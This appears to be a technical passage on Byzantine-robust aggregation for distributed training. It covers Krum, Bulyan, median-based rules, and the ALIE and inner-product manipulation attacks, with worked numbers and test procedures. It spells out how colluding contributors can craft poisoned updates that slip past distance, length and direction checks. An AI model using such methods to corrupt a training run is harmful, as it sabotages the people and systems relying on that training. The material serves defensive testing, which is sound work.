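Krum returns a single update, so it loses the benefit of pooling. With 16 honest contributors, that update is about four times as noisy as the average. MultiKrum reduces this loss by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates. Practitioners have long preferred it, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that it is robust. For 3 attackers among 15 contributors, their formulas give an upper bound on the squared error of about 4.4 times the honest updates' variance for MultiKrum and 7.8 times for Krum.

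Krum has another weakness because it measures only the total distance between updates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that two honest updates differ slightly in every parameter, and that over d parameters these differences add up to a distance proportional to √d. An attacker can match the honest updates in almost every parameter and put all of that distance into one. In a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the attacker could move one parameter by roughly 32,000 times the typical difference between honest values while staying about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

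El Mhamdi and colleagues took the mean of the honest updates and searched for the largest number they could add to one entry without the rule rejecting the result. An attacker who can't see the honest updates can start from a gradient computed on its own machine. In experiments on two standard image datasets, training with several distance-based rules produced poor or useless models under this attack. Training with these rules had been proved to converge, but not necessarily to a good model.

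Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each parameter. It runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. This reduces the shift an attacker can cause in one parameter from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d, but it requires at least 4f + 3 contributors.

Centred clipping also limits each update's total distance from a central estimate, so one attacker among n participants can use the whole clipping radius τ on a single parameter and shift it by τ/n in one pass, which may be a large change for that parameter. The median and the trimmed mean prevent this, but they let attackers shift every parameter at once within the range of honest values. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022),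 the total error of these two rules across d parameters can grow with √d under weak assumptions about the noise, while some more complex rules avoid that growth.

### Majority vote on signs

The majority vote on signs is the same as their coordinate-wise median. In the five-worker example, plus wins by four votes to one. The vote's limit on the fraction of colluding attackers is 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest contributor gets the sign right. If a fraction δ of the n contributors are attackers and all of them vote the wrong way, the expected number of correct votes is (1 − δ)np, which is more than half of n only if δ is below the limit.

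*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* relates p to the signal-to-noise ratio S, the size of a parameter's true gradient divided by one contributor's noise. For symmetric noise with a single peak, p is at least ½ + S/(2√(4 + S²)). The guaranteed tolerance is therefore about 31% when S is 1, but less than 5% when S is 0.1. Each parameter has its own ratio, so the same attackers can lose the vote on some parameters and win it on others. The ratio also falls as training approaches a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks.

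A larger batch helps, since using four times as many examples doubles S. But the convergence theorem in that paper assumes that each worker uses as many examples per step as there are steps in the run, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 examples per worker at every step.

### Attacker limits and all-reduce

The table gives the largest number of attackers that each rule can withstand. For the vote, withstanding attackers means that honest contributors still win on average. For the other rules, it means that attackers can move the result only by a limited amount, although they may still slow training.

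| Rule | Condition on attackers | Most attackers among 15 | Each contributor sends | Works with Butterfly All-Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | fewer than half | 7 | one number per parameter | yes |
| Trimmed mean | at most b, with b below n/2 | 7 | one number per parameter | yes |
| Centred clipping | at most 10% in the proof; fewer than half in principle | 1 in the proof; 7 in principle | one number per parameter | yes, with separate clipping for each slice |
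| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 6 | one number per parameter | only with an extra exchange |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 3 | one number per parameter | only with an extra exchange |
| Majority vote on signs | δ below 1 − 1/(2p) | 6 if p = 0.9; 1 if p = 0.55 | one bit per parameter | yes |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum that lets it withstand attackers making up just under half of the workers, such as 7 of 15. In a pipeline stage of ten workers, the original Krum can withstand three attackers and Bulyan only one.

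The median and trimmed mean suit Butterfly All-Reduce because the contributor who averages a slice can compute either one for each parameter instead, without extra traffic. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) makes the same point about parameters stored on several servers, and adds that Krum would need the servers to communicate. They would have to exchange partial distances between updates, since no server sees a whole update. For 15 contributors that is only 105 numbers per slice, but it gives a dishonest participant something else to falsify. Krum's computation also grows with the square of the number of contributors, while the median's grows linearly.

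Gorbunov and colleagues split centred clipping across contributors, with each one clipping deviations only within the slice of the update it combines. The clipping radius must therefore be set for a slice instead of the whole update. With 16 equal slices and evenly spread noise, it should be about a quarter of the full radius. Each contributor sends data on the order of d + n², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of contributors. With a billion parameters and 100 contributors, the n² term is only 10,000.

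Ring all-reduce, a common way to combine updates, does not work with the median, trimmed mean or Krum. Contributors pass running sums around a ring, so nobody sees the individual values that these rules need.

Without a trusted server, attackers can report false results for a slice, and they can also prevent peers from collecting identical sets of gradients, so that honest peers end up with different results. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) noted the second problem in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* and added a step in which peers bring their results close together.

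Compression can also stop the median from updating some parameters. To save bandwidth, each contributor may send only the largest entries of its update, with the rest treated as zero. If fewer than half of the contributors send a non-zero value for a parameter, the median is zero and the parameter doesn't change. An operator who wants to use the median with this kind of compression has to test them together first.

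### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Even when every contributor is honest, robust rules discard useful information. If the noise follows a bell curve and there are many contributors, the median's variance is 57% higher than the average's. Trimming 10% from each end raises the variance by 6%, and trimming 25% raises it by 20%. Where noise dominates, the number of samples needed rises by the same percentages.

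Asymmetric noise is a more serious problem for the median, because it causes a bias that adding contributors does not remove. Karimireddy and colleagues gave the example of a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. Each of 16 workers used one example per step. Even without attackers, models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes, and learned nothing about the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

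This result is worrying for language models because language data has many rare words and patterns. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured gradient noise while training a small GPT-style model on web text and found that extreme values were much more common than in a bell curve. Extreme values do not bias the median if they are equally common on both sides, so an operator should also measure the asymmetry. Larger batches reduce the asymmetry. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, the median's extra error term is inversely proportional to the number of examples per machine, so four times as many examples cut it to a quarter while halving the noise.

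In 2022, Gorbunov and colleagues tested how their protocol affects accuracy by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest peers. Compared with ordinary All-Reduce, final accuracy was 0.6% worse with a clipping radius of τ = 1 and 0.1% better with τ = 10. Training with the coordinate-wise median did not converge. Each peer processed only eight images per step, and asymmetric noise from such small batches may have prevented convergence. They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, and its loss was at most 1.3% higher than with All-Reduce at either radius.

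These models are small and old by current standards, and more recent experiments do not establish how much robust rules degrade large language models when there are no attackers. Bolatov and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with about 400,000 parameters on Shakespeare, with 3 attackers among 20 workers. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied one of three robust rules. Under sign flipping, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 10.22 with the geometric median and 10.34 with either Krum or the coordinate-wise median, so the choice of rule made little difference after the neighbour averaging. They reported no run without attackers, so these figures do not show how much the rules themselves worsen perplexity. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports only a marginal loss of accuracy without attacks for a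 newer rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input.

An operator can measure how much each candidate rule harms training by training a small version of the model with that rule and another with the plain average. *ByzFL* provides all the rules above except Bulyan and the majority vote, and several attacks to test them against. González and colleagues score a rule by its result under the most damaging attack, which is sensible because a rule that resists one attack may fail under another. However, they use the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so a run that improves and then collapses can still score well. To detect divergence, the operator needs to compare the final losses.

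## Testing a defence against small coordinated shifts ("a little is enough")

The median and the trimmed mean keep each parameter within the range of honest values, but that range can be wide. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues built an attack, ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), that exploits this. In every round, the attackers all shift each parameter in the same direction by the same small multiple of the spread of the honest values. An operator can simulate ALIE on a small model before opening a run to strangers. It is a harder test than scaled-up or sign-flipped gradients because every number the attackers send could have come from an honest contributor.

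### How the colluders choose their values

The colluders compute ordinary updates and use them to estimate, for each parameter, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates. They then all send the same value, either μ + zσ or μ − zσ, where z sets the strength of the attack.

Suppose three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, so that μ is 1.0 and σ is 0.1. Two colluders using z = 0.43 both send 0.957. The sorted values are 0.9, 0.957, 0.957, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is the colluders' value. It falls in the middle because the honest 0.9 is even further below the mean.

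If both colluders had sent −10,000, the median would have been 0.9, a larger shift. An attacker facing only the median therefore has no reason to keep its values close to the others. But a limit on length would reject −10,000, as would Krum and some versions of the trimmed mean, which discard values far from the rest. A small shift can get past all of these defences. Baruch and colleagues used the same method against every defence they tested, so the attackers don't need to know which one is in use.

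The estimates are rough if they come from only a few updates. The error in μ is about 0.29σ with 12 updates and 0.58σ with three. Colluders can reduce it by computing more honest updates than they have accounts, but this takes extra compute.

### The largest shift that still looks central

Let n be the number of contributors and m the number of attackers. To control the median, the attackers need a majority of ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ values at or beyond their own, where the brackets mean rounding down. They supply m of these themselves, so the number of honest values that must lie further out is

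s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m.

If honest values follow a bell curve, a share Φ(z) of them lies below μ + zσ and the rest lies above. There are n − m honest contributors, so on average (n − m)(1 − Φ(z)) of them lie further out than the attackers. Setting this equal to s gives the largest z:

Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m).

The first version of the paper used (n − s)/n instead. Its example has 24 attackers among 50 workers, so s is 2, the fraction is 48/50 = 0.96 and z is 1.75. This makes z too large, because it assumes that any of the 50 workers could send values further from the mean than the attackers do, although 24 of them are the attackers, who all send the same value.

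The version submitted to NeurIPS no longer had this problem. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer restated the submission's condition with the fraction derived above, (n − m − s)/(n − m). With that fraction, the example gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a z of 1.43.

| Attackers | Honest values needed further out | z by the first version | z by the later formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
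| 7 of 15 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 12 of 51 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 15 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Even the later formula yields the required number of honest values only on average. With 24 attackers among 50, two or more honest values lie beyond the attackers' value for about 60% of parameters at z = 1.43, but for only 28% at z = 1.75. The attack is only slightly weaker on the other parameters, because the median still lands among the highest honest values.

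The table suggests that a small minority of attackers is limited to a small z, but attackers can exceed these limits and still do harm. Baruch and colleagues ran their experiments at z = 1 and z = 1.5, although the later formula gives a limit of only 0.36 for their 12 attackers among 51 workers. A larger z can work against Bulyan, for example, because it first selects 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 attackers' updates are among them, the limit for the second stage rises to 1.11. An operator should therefore test a range of z values and treat the formula as a starting point.

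### What the original experiments found

The 2019 experiments trained two small image classifiers, one with about 80,000 parameters on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other with about a million on CIFAR-10. Up to 12 of the 51 workers were attackers, the most that Bulyan can withstand in a group of that size.

Baruch and colleagues first measured how a shift of a given size affects accuracy. They made all the workers shift every parameter by zσ, averaged the results without any defence and recorded the best accuracy reached during training.

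| Shift by all workers | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either task. A shift of half a standard deviation (0.5σ) lowered accuracy by 7 points on MNIST and by more than half on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues expected this difference, because workers' gradients vary more on a harder task, which makes σ larger relative to the gradient. A parameter stops improving when the shift cancels its true gradient, so a steady shift of 0.5σ stops it while that gradient is still half as large as one worker's noise.

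They then tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with 20% attackers and z = 1. The reported drops are relative to the clean accuracy of 59.6%. The shifts in the table below are calculated rather than measured, assuming 10 attackers among 51 workers and normally distributed noise.

| Rule | Calculated shift per parameter | Reported drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | about 43% |
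| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | about 20% |

Averaging did best because the honest workers dilute the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift by 1σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. The trimmed mean in this experiment kept the values closest to the median. The attackers pull the median towards themselves, so the rule mostly discards honest values from the other side, which would have balanced the attack. Under the same assumptions, the ordinary median and a trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end would both move by about 0.3σ, less than the version tested but more than the average.

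Krum fails for a different reason. Each honest update has its own noise, with variance σ² per coordinate, so the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2σ² per coordinate. The attackers' update replaces the noise with a shift of zσ, so its squared distance from an honest update averages only (1 + z²)σ². When z is below 1, the attackers' update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum selects it. Sending identical copies lowers its score further, because the distance between copies is zero. With only 5% attackers, Krum's accuracy fell by 33%. With 20%, it fell by 66%, close to the 65% drop when every worker shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum chose an attacker nearly every time.

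Bulyan uses Krum to select its candidates, so most or all of the attackers reach its second stage, where they make up a larger share than before. The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST with 12 attackers and z = 1.5.

Plain averaging is still unsafe because a single oversized update can set the average to any value. Baruch and colleagues pointed out that one colluder could send an enormous update in case the server averages, while the rest use ALIE in case it doesn't. A length limit before averaging would remove the enormous update and keep the benefit of dilution, so an operator should include this combination in the test. However, colluders can still put all the length they are allowed into a few parameters.

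### How visible the attack is

A defence cannot detect the attack from any single value, because at z = 1 about 16% of honest values lie further from the mean on the same side. Where noise dominates, the length of the whole update is also normal, because a shift of 1σ in every parameter is about as long as an honest worker's noise. Even at z = 1.5, the update would stay within a limit of three times the median length.

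A malicious update looks less ordinary when its parameters are considered together. An honest update lies above the mean for about half of the parameters, while the original attack lies above it for all of them. A filter that counts positive and negative entries, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, could detect this. Colluders can avoid detection by such a filter by choosing a random sign for each parameter and using the same signs in every round, because the limit on z is the same in both directions. Their deviations would still all be the same size relative to σ, whereas in honest bell-curve noise about 38% of deviations are smaller than 0.5σ and 5% are larger than 2σ.

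The most obvious sign of the original attack is identical submissions, which a simple equality test catches. An attacker can defeat that test by adding a little noise to each copy, but the copies remain much closer together than honest updates are. The defender can detect this by comparing the distances between all pairs of updates.

To pass a distance check as well, colluders have to weaken the attack. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over many parameters, so that honest updates all lie about equally far apart. Each colluder's deviation from the mean must then be as long as an honest worker's, and any two colluders' deviations must be at right angles, as honest workers' deviations are. The average of m such deviations is shorter than each of them by a factor of √m. Ten colluders can therefore share a shift of at most about 0.32σ per parameter, compared with 1σ if they all send the same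 update. In a plain average of 51 workers, this reduces the shift from 0.2σ to 0.06σ.

Ten honest workers would also miss the true mean by about 0.32σ on average, but in a different direction each time, whereas the colluders always push the same way. The colluders have more freedom if honest distances vary widely, for example because contributors use different batch sizes. Against Krum, only one of them has to send the shifted update, as Baruch and colleagues noted, because Krum returns a single submission.

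The attack also shows up in a contributor's past updates, because averaging them reduces the noise but not the shift. The shift reaches five times the remaining noise after 25 rounds at z = 1 and after about 190 rounds at z = 0.36. Combining evidence from many parameters can reduce the number of rounds needed. Colluders could avoid building up a record by choosing new signs every round, but most of their shifts would then cancel out in the model too, so changing accounts would work better. Worker momentum, the main defence proposed against ALIE, relies on the same difference between noise and shift.

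The loss curve is a poor guide, because a run under ALIE may simply improve more slowly or level off early.

### The reviewers' objection

One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the paper's message was just the tautology that defences fail when their assumptions do not hold. Blanchard and colleagues had already stated, for example, that Krum's guarantee requires the noise in honest updates to be small enough compared with the gradient. The reviewer wanted a fuller analysis of what was wrong with such assumptions, in particular whether honest updates vary too much for robust statistics to work. The meta-reviewer judged the attack effective in a wide range of settings but asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the defences might still be robust in their original setting.

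In the published abstract, Baruch and colleagues argued that honest workers vary enough for the attack to work even on a dataset as simple as MNIST, and that the defences then consistently select attackers and discard honest workers. The attack doesn't refute the proofs behind the defences, but a proof doesn't help an operator whose training doesn't meet its conditions. Those conditions also become harder to meet as the gradient shrinks during training.

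The first version of the paper claimed that ALIE overcame all existing defences. A second reviewer asked whether it could break DRACO, which uses redundant gradients and assumes nothing about how the attackers behave. The same reviewer thought that testing three models on small datasets, all with one fixed set-up, was far too little to validate an attack.

A third reviewer noted that the submission did not specify whether its 12 attackers could see the honest updates. If they could, the experiments did not support the claim that attackers don't need this access. The reviewer also asked how many workers an attacker must control to make good estimates of the honest updates. That number matters less in an open run where attackers can read everyone's updates before submitting their own.

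### ALIE in recent tests

The 2019 accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small even for that time and the defences used no information from earlier rounds. The attack has become a standard test, usually with better-informed attackers.

In 2026, Bolatov and colleagues gave the attackers the exact mean and spread of the honest workers' updates. They used z = 1 with 3 attackers among 20 workers, although the formula allows only 0.07. They trained a small GPT-style model with worker momentum, neighbour averaging and updates rescaled to a fixed length. ALIE did slightly more harm than sign flipping. Perplexity under ALIE was between 10.59 and 10.73, depending on the robust rule, which is 3 to 4% higher than under sign flipping with the same rules. Each worker held a different part of the text, which increases the honest spread and lets ALIE shift its updates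 further than if everyone sampled from the same data.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, tested a much larger attacker share, with 8 of 20 workers sending μ − zσ. The attackers also knew all the honest messages. In this defence, each honest worker smooths its gradients twice, which reduces the spread that ALIE exploits. In a simplified model with one parameter, they showed that the second smoothing cuts the remaining noise variance by up to half. For a fixed z, this would reduce the attackers' shift by up to 29%. On a simple classification task, their methods converged faster than three earlier ones under ALIE and other attacks.

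A fixed z may not be the most damaging value against a particular defence. *ByzFL*, the testing library by González and colleagues, therefore includes a stronger version called Opt-ALIE, which tries a range of z values on the current honest updates and keeps the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest mean.

The operator should restrict this search to shifts that pass the run's other filters. Against the median, a larger z always moves the result at least as far as a smaller one, so the search will tend towards the top of its range and may choose a shift that any length check would reject. The shift that moves the update furthest in one round also may not slow training the most, because direction matters too. In one example from González and colleagues, 2 of 12 contributors were attackers and the honest ones held very different data. A trimmed mean combined with clipping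 and neighbour averaging performed well under Opt-ALIE but suffered under two other attacks.

To test a defence, operators can start with the largest attacker share they expect and give the attackers the true mean and spread of the honest updates. They can then try z from 0.25 to 2 in steps of 0.25, keeping the sign of each parameter's shift fixed throughout a run. Each setting needs one run where the attackers send identical updates and one where their updates vary, because a duplicate check may stop only the identical ones. The batch size should match that of the real run, because using a quarter of the examples per update would double σ and exaggerate the attack.

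During each run, the operator should record how far the combined update moves from the honest mean, measured in σ, and how many of the attackers' updates the defence accepts. The last step is to compare the final loss with that of several clean runs.

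## Testing a defence against updates that point the wrong way (inner-product manipulation)

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) targets the direction of the combined update, whereas ALIE shifts each parameter by a multiple of the spread among honest updates, regardless of the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) starts from a gap in the guarantees behind robust aggregation. Those guarantees limit how far the combined update can be from the true gradient, but an update can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way.

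Suppose a rule keeps the combined value for one parameter within 0.3 of the true gradient. If the true gradient is 1, the combined value is at least 0.7 and the loss falls. If the true gradient is 0.1, the combined value can be −0.2, which raises the loss even though the error is still within 0.3. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so an error that did little harm early on can reverse the update later.

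### The descent condition

The inner product of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if the updates point broadly the same way and negative if they point in opposing directions. Xie and colleagues proposed that a rule should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if

⟨g, E[combined update]⟩ ≥ 0,

where g is the true gradient and E is the average over the random choice of training examples. If the steps are small enough, the loss then does not rise on average. They accepted the older proofs as correct but argued that a bounded distance is not enough to secure training.

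Their condition is only a bare minimum, because a combined update of zero satisfies it but teaches the model nothing. A more useful quantity to record in a test is ⟨g, u⟩/‖g‖², where u is the combined update. A value of 1 means that the component of u along g is as long as g itself, 0.5 means that it is half as long, and a negative value means that the step is in a direction that increases the loss. The tester should estimate g from separate honest batches, because the honest mean of the same round shares its noise with the honest updates in u.

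To make the combined update point the wrong way, every attacker sends −ε times the mean of the honest updates. If a fraction δ of participants are attackers, a plain average reverses direction only when ε exceeds (1 − δ)/δ, as with a scaled-up sign flip. The median and Krum can reverse at much smaller values of ε.

### Why a large ε breaks the median

In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

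Sending −4,000 would not change the result. If both attackers sent −0.01 instead (ε = 0.1), the median would be −0.01, which also has the wrong sign but is only a tenth as large. A large ε therefore pushes the median as far as the honest values allow.

Xie and colleagues proved a result for the worst case, in which the honest workers outnumber the attackers by one (m − 2q = 1, for m workers and q attackers). If all the attackers send values below the smallest honest value, that smallest honest value becomes the median. On average, it lies at least σ/√(m − q − 1) below the true gradient. If every parameter's gradient is smaller than this threshold, attackers can make the combined update point uphill on average. For 25 workers and 12 attackers, the threshold is σ/√12, or 0.29σ.

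This threshold is cautious if the noise follows a bell curve. The smallest of 13 honest values then lies 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attackers can reverse any parameter whose gradient is below 1.67σ. In the image classifier that Bernstein and colleagues measured, every parameter's gradient fell below that level during training, so under that assumption this many attackers could have reversed all of them.

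However, the theorem can fail when the noise is very lopsided. Its inequality holds for the spread of the honest values within one round, but not always for the long-run standard deviation σ. For example, if a worker's value is 100 once in 10,000 draws and 0 otherwise, σ is about 1 and the true gradient is 0.01, far below 0.29σ. But no honest value is negative, so attackers cannot push the median below zero.

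With ordinary noise, a long run usually meets the condition eventually. The gradient shrinks towards zero, but σ does not, because different examples still produce different gradients. Larger batches lower σ and the threshold, which only delays the problem.

### Why a small ε breaks Krum

Krum rejects values far from the rest, but it can still select a small reversed update. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest workers, whose updates average 0.217, and three attackers, who all send −0.1. With these nine workers, Krum scores each update by its distance to its four nearest neighbours.

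| Value | Sent by | Squared distances to the four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | three attackers | 0, 0, 0.0100, 0.0144 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | honest worker | 0.0004, 0.0100, 0.0100, 0.0100 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | honest worker | 0.0004, 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0144 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | honest worker | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0196, 0.0576 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | honest worker | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.0576 | 0.1440 |
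| 0.38 | honest worker | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296 | 0.2160 |
| 0.50 | honest worker | 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296, 0.2304 | 0.4320 |

Krum returns −0.1, the value the three attackers sent, because each attacker's update has two identical copies at distance zero and needs only two honest neighbours to complete its score. At the largest attacker share that Krum allows, an attacker's update never needs more than two honest neighbours, however many workers take part. If the attackers had sent −2.17 (ε = 10), each would have scored above 9 and Krum would have returned 0.14.

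The theorem for Krum has more conditions than the one for the median. It assumes that no honest update lies further from the honest mean than the length of that mean, and that ε is small compared with the gap between the closest honest updates. It also requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which is 884 for ε = 0.1. With 14 honest workers, as in the experiments below, the theorem covers only values of ε above about 1.4, so the evidence that Krum fails at smaller values is experimental. Xie and colleagues noted that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their example with six honest workers doesn't meet them.

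### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 25 workers, each using 50 images per step, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attack began after some epochs of clean training. They randomly reselected the attackers at every step, so a worker's history would have been of little use to a defender.

| What each attacker sends | Median, 12 attackers | Krum, 11 attackers |
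|---|---|---|
| 10 times the honest mean (ε = −10) | trains successfully | – |
| zeros (ε = 0) | stalls | – |
| −0.1 times the honest mean | fails | fails |
| −0.5 times the honest mean | – | fails |
| −1 times the honest mean | – | fails |
| −10 times the honest mean | fails | trains successfully |

The success at ε = −10 is no great credit to the median, since the attackers were pushing in the right direction.

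The stall at ε = 0 is more surprising. Xie and colleagues suggested that such updates increase the variance of training. Another, simpler explanation is that with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If a parameter's gradient equals σ, each honest worker has an 84% chance of getting the sign right, and all 13 agree in about 11% of rounds. If that chance is 60%, they agree in about 0.1% of rounds. Even when they agree, the median is the honest value closest to zero. Enough idle contributors sending zeros to collect a reward would do the same damage, so an operator who uses the median should reject all-zero updates.

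Earlier tests missed these failures because they used other attacks. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers with mislabelled data, whose gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, the version that Krum rejects.

### How visible the attack is

The length of the attackers' updates depends on ε and on how noisy the honest updates are. When noise dominates, the mean of 14 honest updates is only about 27% as long as a single one, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker's update is then about 3% of normal length at ε = 0.1, 27% at ε = 1 and 2.7 times normal length at ε = 10. Xu and colleagues' length filter would reject the update at ε = 0.1 as too short, but would accept the updates at ε = 1, which defeated Krum, and at ε = 10, which defeated the median. With little noise,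 an update at ε = 10 is nearly ten times normal length, and the filter would reject it.

A reversed honest mean is easier to detect by its direction than an ordinary flipped gradient, because it contains less noise. Suppose again that each worker's noise is ten times as long as the true gradient and spread over 1,000 directions. A flipped gradient's cosine with an honest update then averages −0.01, well within the random scatter of about 0.03. With 14 honest workers, the reversed honest mean's cosine averages −0.28, so a direction check would catch it easily. An equality test would also catch identical copies, as with ALIE.

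Attackers can be harder to detect when they use less information. If they reverse the average of 11 gradients that they computed themselves, the cosine between their update and an honest one averages only −0.03. That is about the same size as the scatter, so a single round would provide little evidence against them.

### What the attackers need to know

Xie and colleagues defined the attack using the exact mean of the honest updates, but attackers who can sample from the same data hardly need it. Against the median, they only have to guess the sign of each parameter's gradient and send a value beyond the honest ones in the opposite direction.

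Suppose 12 of 25 workers attack, the noise follows a bell curve and a parameter's true gradient is 0.1σ. If the attackers guess the gradient's sign by averaging their own 12 gradients, they are right about 64% of the time, and the median of all 25 updates is −0.35σ on average. If they use the mean of the honest gradients instead, the median is −0.37σ on average. Seeing other people's updates helps attackers much more when contributors hold different data, because the attackers' own gradients may then point in a different direction from the honest ones.

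Gorbunov and colleagues tested IPM on an image classifier with 7 of 16 peers attacking, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.6. Training recovered when they used the smaller clipping radius and also recomputed one peer's gradient per step. They left IPM and ALIE out of their language-model test on 16 machines because the attackers would have needed an extra All-Reduce round at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across real machines. That is a weak reason for an operator to ignore these attacks, because someone who controls several accounts from one data centre can average their gradients locally.

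In open runs, participants post their updates publicly, which removes most of the remaining obstacle. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run that Lidin and colleagues described, an attacker could have downloaded the posted updates, averaged them, reversed the result and uploaded it before the round closed, without exchanging anything with accomplices. The download is manageable even for a large model. The compression settings that Lidin and colleagues gave for Covenant-72B imply about 2 gigabytes per update, and participants have to download the selected updates anyway.

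The attacker still has to act before the deadline, so it cannot use updates that others post at the last moment. Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol prevents attackers from basing their updates on those of other peers in the same round. It makes every peer publish a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits the peer to a value without revealing it, before peers exchange gradients. Attackers could still reverse the previous round's combined update, which everyone knows, but this works only if successive updates point in similar directions.

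Normalising every update to the same length, as in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, makes ε irrelevant but gives a reversed honest mean more influence. The mean contains less noise than a single update, so more of its fixed length lies along the true gradient. Suppose again that each contributor's noise is ten times as long as the gradient, and ignore compression. If 4 of 15 contributors send the reversed honest mean, they outweigh the other 11 and the combined update points uphill. Ordinary sign flipping by the same four would leave 7/15 of the signal. Three attackers sending the reversed mean would only shorten the combined update, and the run's final step would undo that by keeping only signs. The four would first have to get past the run's scoring of updates by their effect on the loss.

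### Recent tests

Worker momentum reduces the noise in each submission, which makes the descent condition harder to violate. With β = 0.9, the bell-curve threshold for 12 attackers among 25 workers falls from 1.67σ to about 0.38σ. The attack therefore becomes effective later in training, when gradients have shrunk further.

Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, tested IPM with momentum and several aggregation rules. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them attackers, and gave each worker a different mix of classes. Before applying a rule, the server averaged the submissions in random pairs. The optimiser was Muon, which uses the direction of the combined update and largely ignores its length. Average accuracy was as follows.

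| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 83.9% | 78.4% |
| Centred clipping | 76.3% | 81.8% | 69.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 22.7% | 25.8% |

The plain average did best because the attack only shortened it. With five attackers, the average is 78% as long as the honest mean at ε = 0.1 and 60% as long at ε = 1. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so an optimiser whose step size doesn't depend on the average's length performs almost as well as it would without the attack.

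The plain average still isn't safe, since these five attackers could reverse it with any ε above 4. In a harder test, the attacker tried four candidate updates against the geometric median in each round and sent the one that gave the combined update the smallest inner product with the honest mean. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with the plain average, no better than guessing, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

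When the server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, the coordinate-wise median's result at ε = 0.1 rose from 22.3% to 83.6%. Neither result used the random pairing.

Momentum helped less than the noise calculation suggests. With the geometric median and ε = 0.1, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points without momentum, 4.7 with β = 0.9 and 14.4 with β = 0.97. Accuracy under attack was still higher with β = 0.9 than without momentum, 83.3% against 74.9%, because momentum improved training in general. Differences between the workers' data may explain the larger drops, since momentum averages out random noise but not lasting differences between workers. When 8 of the 25 workers attacked, accuracy was 69.1% when the workers' data differed most and 90.1% when their data were nearly alike.

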